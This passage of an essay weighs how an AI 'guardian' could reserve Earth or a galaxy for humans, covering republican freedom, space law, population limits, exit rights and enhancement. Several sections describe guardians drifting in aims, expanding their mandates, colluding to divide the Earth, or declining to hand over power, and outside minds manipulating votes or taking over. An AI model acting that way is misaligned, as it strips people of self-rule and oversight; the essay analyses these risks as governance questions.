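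Pettit's account gives the comparison with nature some support. Natural obstacles, such as a mountain range that cuts a village off from its neighbours, can leave people unable to do things, but they don't put anyone under another's control. If a guardian were really like the mountains, the people inside would lose the option of building far more capable minds, but they wouldn't be subject to anyone.

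Unlike mountains, a guardian would have to decide whether a new chip, a brain implant or a network of ordinary computers broke the ban, and kh expects it to make very many such subtle decisions. If the people inside can't appeal against them, the guardian has some of the discretion that republicans object to. The limits would also restrict only what the guardian was willing to do, because a machine able to find and destroy every forbidden computer on Earth would also be able to destroy a parliament.

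Whether fixed limits are enough depends on what makes power arbitrary, and republicans disagree about that. On the procedural view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, power is not arbitrary if effective, commonly known rules reliably control it, even when circumstances change. A guardian with dependable limits could pass this test. On the democratic view, the people subject to the power have to control it themselves. Pettit illustrates this with Andrea, who gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice. Bob can refuse to return them tonight without dominating her, because he is following her instructions.

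The people who set up a protected space might be in Andrea's position. Their grandchildren would not, because they would inherit its limits and have no way to ask for them to be lifted. Existing democracies also bind later generations. Since 1949, Germany's constitution has forbidden amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, and few people think this makes Germans unfree. But German judges enforce the rule, and Germans could adopt a new constitution as a last resort.

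A guardian could allow something similar by lifting the ban if people voted for that several times within, say, thirty years. That would bring the arrangement much closer to self-rule. But it would also give any outside mind that wanted the Earth a reason to influence the votes, and one generation's decision to build far more capable minds could end self-rule for all the generations after it.

### Four kinds of guardian

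A single AI with a narrow task is the simplest guardian, but its aims could drift over thousands of years of repairs and upgrades. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how a regime could prevent such drift in its AI workforce by saving a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and continually replacing the workforce with fresh copies. The same method would keep a guardian's aims constant, but it would also preserve any mistake in the original for as long as the guardian lasted.

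Even without drift, the guardian's task could grow. Rost describes three ways an authority's limited mandate could expand. People might vote to give it more work because it does its present work so well. It might exceed its powers in an emergency, such as a pandemic, and receive approval afterwards because it saved lives. Or its task might have no clear limit. A guardian that must prevent forbidden AI has some reason to inspect chip factories, then universities, and then private conversations about how to avoid inspection.

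Ancient Rome tried to control this danger by appointing dictators for no more than six months. In the traditional story, Cincinnatus took office in 458 BC, won his war in sixteen days and resigned. But Rost points out that Cincinnatus lived among people who could shame or punish him if he stayed in office. A far more capable guardian would not face that pressure, so it would resign only if it wanted to.

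Several guardians could watch one another. Suppose there are three, each with a 1 percent chance of going wrong in a given century, and any two can stop the third. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two go wrong is about 1 in 3,400. But they might share a flaw because the same company trained them or the same founders wrote their instructions. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of a shared flaw raises the total risk to about 1 in 770. The guardians could also agree to divide the Earth among themselves without any of them malfunctioning. Rost thinks checks between machines could reduce the danger of relying on one system. These checks would not give the people inside any more control.

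A treaty among the minds outside might make a separate guardian unnecessary. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that countries could build "treaty bots" to enforce agreements, or verifiably restrict their automated armies so that they had to comply. If far more capable minds could do the same, their promises to one another might be much more reliable than human treaties. But, as with the Antarctic Treaty, the agreement could fail if one party came to dominate. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that such commitments could last indefinitely even if everyone came to regret them, which would be a problem if the treaty put the boundary in the wrong place.

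Distance is the only barrier that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. Once the expansion of the universe had separated a galaxy from every other civilisation, no outside mind, however capable, could conquer it. But the neighbouring galaxies would have to stay empty, or the settlers would have to wait until expansion carried them out of reach, which could take more than 100 billion years. Isolation also wouldn't stop the settlers from building AI themselves, so kh's galaxy would still need a guardian inside it.

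| Guardian | If aims drift | If it reinterprets the rules | If someone attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI with a narrow task | Comparison with a saved copy may reveal the change | Nobody can overrule it | One defeat ends the protection |
| Several AIs | The others may correct one that changes | A majority can reject an odd reading, or adopt one | An attacker has to defeat or bribe several |
| Treaty among outside minds | Members may stop wanting what they signed | Members may settle the meaning without humans | It fails if one member outgrows the rest |
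| Permanent distance | The AI inside can still change | The AI inside still decides what the ban covers | Attack from outside is impossible |

The size of the space affects how easily a guardian could defend it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, though they know of no standard study of the question. One reason is that defenders could surround a system with dust. A spacecraft that hit one milligram of dust at 99 percent of the speed of light would release about as much energy as 130 tons of TNT. An attacker could slow down, but that would give the defenders more time. This advantage would not help humans who had only the Earth, because the other minds would already be inside the solar system. Reserving the whole solar system for humans would therefore make defence easier as well as giving people more room.

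### What space law allows

Current law gives little support to a human reserve beyond the Earth. More than 110 countries have joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids nations from claiming any part of space as territory. The treaty also bans nuclear weapons in orbit, requires countries to use the Moon and other celestial bodies only for peaceful purposes, and gives all countries free access to every area of those bodies. So no government could lawfully close Mars to everyone else, and humanity would need a new agreement to reserve the solar system.

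The Outer Space Treaty does not clearly forbid mining Mercury to build a Dyson swarm. Governments must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, but Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) notes that it is unclear which private uses of space resources would break the rules. A 2015 American law lets US citizens own and sell the resources they extract in space. The 1979 Moon Agreement treats the resources of the Moon and other bodies in the solar system as the common heritage of mankind, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

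No space treaty expressly protects the Earth's sunlight. The Outer Space Treaty requires countries to show due regard for one another's interests and to consult before doing anything that could cause harmful interference. A government could argue that darkening the planet breaches both duties. But the treaty has no court of its own, and any member can leave on a year's notice. It also places its duties on governments, so it barely covers an AI that no government controls.

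Forethought thinks whoever reaches resources in space first will probably keep them indefinitely, an outcome it calls "seizers keepers". To prevent this, it suggests delaying large-scale mining and settlement, perhaps with limits that take effect only when an intelligence explosion begins or the space economy reaches 1 percent of the Earth's. A short clause in a future space law could also require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system. Forethought presents these as ideas to investigate, and thinks governments may have only a few years between taking space settlement seriously and seeing it happen.

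The astronomer Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan went further in a 2019 paper, proposing that people use no more than an eighth of the solar system's resources and leave the rest as wilderness. This limit is less cautious than it may sound, because use would only have to double three times to go from an eighth to everything. If use grew by 3.5 percent a year, that would take about 60 years.

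A far more capable mind could ignore all these rules. They would matter most while governments could still control the companies that build and launch machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that other countries would be more likely to stop a grab for resources early if it clearly broke the law. The law would also give humans an established claim to their sunlight, which might influence a mind that respected property. Forethought would make major new laws expire unless people renewed them, and cites Thomas Jefferson's view that no generation should bind the next for more than 19 years. Expiry is sensible for rules about mining, but dangerous for a boundary that humans might be too weak to negotiate again.

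### A park or a country?

Sue Donaldson and the philosopher Will Kymlicka considered a similar relationship in *Zoopolis* (2011), a book about what humans owe other animals. They would make domesticated animals fellow citizens and give animals such as city pigeons a right of residence without full citizenship. Wild animals would have sovereignty over their territory, so humans could not colonise it, take its resources as they pleased, or manage the animals for human purposes.

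This goes beyond creating a park like Yellowstone, where animals are protected but humans rule. American officials began returning wolves there in 1995, and officials still decide much of what happens. In the territory Donaldson and Kymlicka imagine, humans would be visitors, even if they were sure they could manage the wolves better. Being able to look after themselves and having an interest in continuing to do so is enough for wild animals to qualify, even without political institutions.

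A protected human space could be run like a park, where the guardian might set the birth rate, choose the crops and preserve picturesque villages, or like a country, where the residents would decide such things, including whether to let the villages fall down. The borders could be the same in both cases. Anyone negotiating for humans would therefore need to ask for authority over what happens inside, as well as a promise that nobody will invade.

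*Zoopolis* also shows the limits of this kind of sovereignty. The wolves would be sovereign because humans had agreed to treat them that way, and humans could change their minds, so by republican standards the wolves would still be subject to human power. Humans under a guardian would probably be in the same position, with a moral claim to govern themselves and, if the guardian respected it, much practical independence, but no power to enforce the claim.

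### How many people could live inside?

Even on a perfectly guarded Earth, people would eventually have to limit their numbers. At 1 percent growth a year, a population of eight billion would grow about 21,000-fold (1.01^1,000) in a thousand years, to 168 trillion people, each with less than a square metre of land. The table shows each person's share of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth at different rates of population growth.

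| Growth a year | People after 1,000 years | Sunlight per person | Land per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 percent | 53 million | 3.3 billion watts | 2.8 million square metres |
| None | 8 billion | 22 million watts | 19,000 square metres |
| 0.1 percent | 22 billion | 8 million watts | 6,900 square metres |
| 0.5 percent | 1.2 trillion | 150,000 watts | 130 square metres |
| 1 percent | 168 trillion | 1,000 watts | 0.9 square metres |

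A thousand watts of sunlight would not feed one person, because a body runs on 100 watts and crops that turn 1 percent of sunlight into food would supply only 10. If the population grew 1 percent a year, food would require all the Earth's sunlight after about 770 years. Heat could be a problem sooner. If everyone used as much energy as a North American does now, and the energy came from fusion or from sunlight collected in space, waste heat would warm the planet by about 1 degree Celsius after roughly 360 years.

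More space would postpone the limit by only a few thousand years. With the Sun's entire output, the population could keep growing at 1 percent a year, with everyone living like North Americans, for about 3,000 years. A galaxy with a hundred billion times as much light would add about 2,500 more years, and in practice fewer, because nobody could cross a large galaxy that fast.

The population need not grow at 1 percent a year. Birth rates are falling in most countries, and the United Nations projected in 2024 that the world's population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Longer lives could change this. If births stayed at about 130 million a year and nobody died, the population would reach nearly 140 billion in a thousand years. Small groups with large families could also change it. A community of one million that grew by 2 percent a year would reach eight billion in about 450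 years, provided its children kept its customs.

People inside could set the population limit themselves. That would be real self-rule, but they might enforce it brutally. China's one-child policy led to forced abortions and sterilisations. If the guardian set the limit, it would control one of the most intimate parts of human life. Emigration would be gentler, but holding the population at eight billion against 1 percent natural growth would mean sending away about 80 million people every year, nearly the population of Germany, and many of them might not want to go.

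### Leaving and being born inside

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights says that everyone may leave any country and return to their own. The right to leave would be especially valuable in a protected human space, because it would give people some protection against a bad government and let them seek medicine or knowledge forbidden inside it. It would also be hard to provide, because someone who left might be entering a world run by minds she couldn't understand, with no human government to look after her.

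Returning would be harder still. She might bring back plans for a forbidden machine without knowing it, or have an implant the guardian would not admit. Other minds might have changed her opinions so skilfully that she believed she had reached them herself. Whoever controlled entry could quarantine people or let them return without their devices, but couldn't easily inspect their beliefs without becoming oppressive.

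kh would let everyone now alive choose whether to enter, but their descendants would be born inside without having chosen. Nobody chooses their birthplace, and that isn't an injustice for someone born in Norway, who can move to Spain. Isolation by the expansion of the universe would protect a human galaxy from conquest better than any other barrier, but children born there could never leave, even if they wanted a different life.

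The US Supreme Court faced a smaller version of this conflict in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). It allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14, because further schooling threatened their way of life. Justice William Douglas objected that the Court should have considered what the children wanted. The philosopher Joel Feinberg later argued that children have a right to an "open future", which adults violate if they close off important choices before the children can make them.

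A protected space could respect this right by teaching children about the outside world and letting them decide as adults. Choosing who teaches them would be difficult, because a far more capable recruiter might persuade nearly everyone to leave, while parents and teachers might know little about the outside world. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that future technology might let believers alter their children's beliefs directly. Banning this would protect the children's choice better than teaching them about the outside world would.

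If many children did leave, the space could slowly empty. Suppose each generation had just enough children to replace itself and 20 percent of those children left. After ten generations, or roughly 300 years, the population would be about 11 percent of its original size. People who want humanity to continue might then be tempted to preserve it by forbidding anyone to leave, which would imprison the people inside.

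### Cruelty that outsiders could stop

kh accepts that outsiders should do nothing even if the people in the human galaxy become fascist or set up a vast system of torture. This rule gives the guardian very little discretion, which is good for self-rule. It is terrible for the victims. It would also be strange to watch it in operation, because a guardian that monitored every laboratory for forbidden machines would probably see every torture chamber as well.

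Governments have not accepted such a strict rule among themselves. In 2005 the members of the United Nations agreed that they have a responsibility to protect people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity when their own state fails to. They have applied the principle unevenly, and many governments fear that powerful countries use it as an excuse for invasion. The need for help and the fear of it would both be greater if the outsider were far more capable than everyone inside.

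Donaldson and Kymlicka face the same question about wild animals. They allow outside help in a catastrophe if the animals can then go on running their own lives, but they reject permanent management to prevent predation and hunger. The philosopher Oscar Horta replies that most wild animals die soon after birth, often painfully, so their territory is more like a failed state than a successful one. Far more capable minds might see human life similarly. They might find heart disease or boring work as intolerable as humans find torture, and take over to prevent them.

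The guardian could offer a way out instead of policing what happens inside. Anyone who asked to leave would receive safe passage, and no government could stop them. This would require much less judgement about how people should live, and a tyrant whose subjects could walk away would have less power over them. A prisoner could ask for help if the guardian was watching, but a two-year-old or a pig on a factory farm couldn't.

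To protect victims who can't ask for help, the founders could list a few crimes that the guardian must stop, such as murder, slavery and torture. Even a short list would need interpretation. Suppose parents refuse an outside cure and their daughter dies of leukaemia. Courts in many countries today would order treatment over the parents' objections if a local hospital could provide it. A guardian that applied the same principle might have to bring in every new medicine, and the space would gradually become part of the world outside. Limiting the list to deliberate violence would make the guardian's role easier to contain, but the girl would still die. The founders would have to accept some deaths like hers or give the guardian much more power.

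### When enhancement becomes a breach

The ban on far more capable minds would be hardest to interpret when the minds had once been human. kh would like humans to become vastly more intelligent if they did it very slowly and carefully, but doubts that anyone could write a ban in advance that allowed this.

A limit on what a person's brain may be made of would be simple to state, but it could forbid her to replace damaged brain tissue and still allow genetic changes that made her children far more capable. A limit on ability would be closer to the purpose of the ban, but someone would have to measure ability and decide what counts as human. A limit on how fast ability may grow would let people adjust to each change, but it would not keep them near the present level for long. If ability grew by 1 percent a year, assuming anyone could measure it that precisely, it would multiply about 21,000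 times in a thousand years, just as a population growing at that rate would.

Slow enhancement could also recreate the original problem inside the space, because people who refused it might eventually need a reserve of their own, with another guardian. The guardian could prevent this by holding everyone to the same limit, but that would deny the others a change they had good reasons to want.

Enhancement might eventually make the guardian unnecessary. The United Nations once supervised eleven territories that other countries governed in trust, and by 1994 all had become independent or joined another state. A guardian could similarly hand over its work once people could defend the boundary themselves, and they would then be fully sovereign. But people inside a protected space would have to rely on the guardian to judge honestly when they were ready, whereas other governments could press a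 trustee to leave. The founders could fix a date for the handover, but they would have to guess how capable people would be by then and what the world outside would be like.
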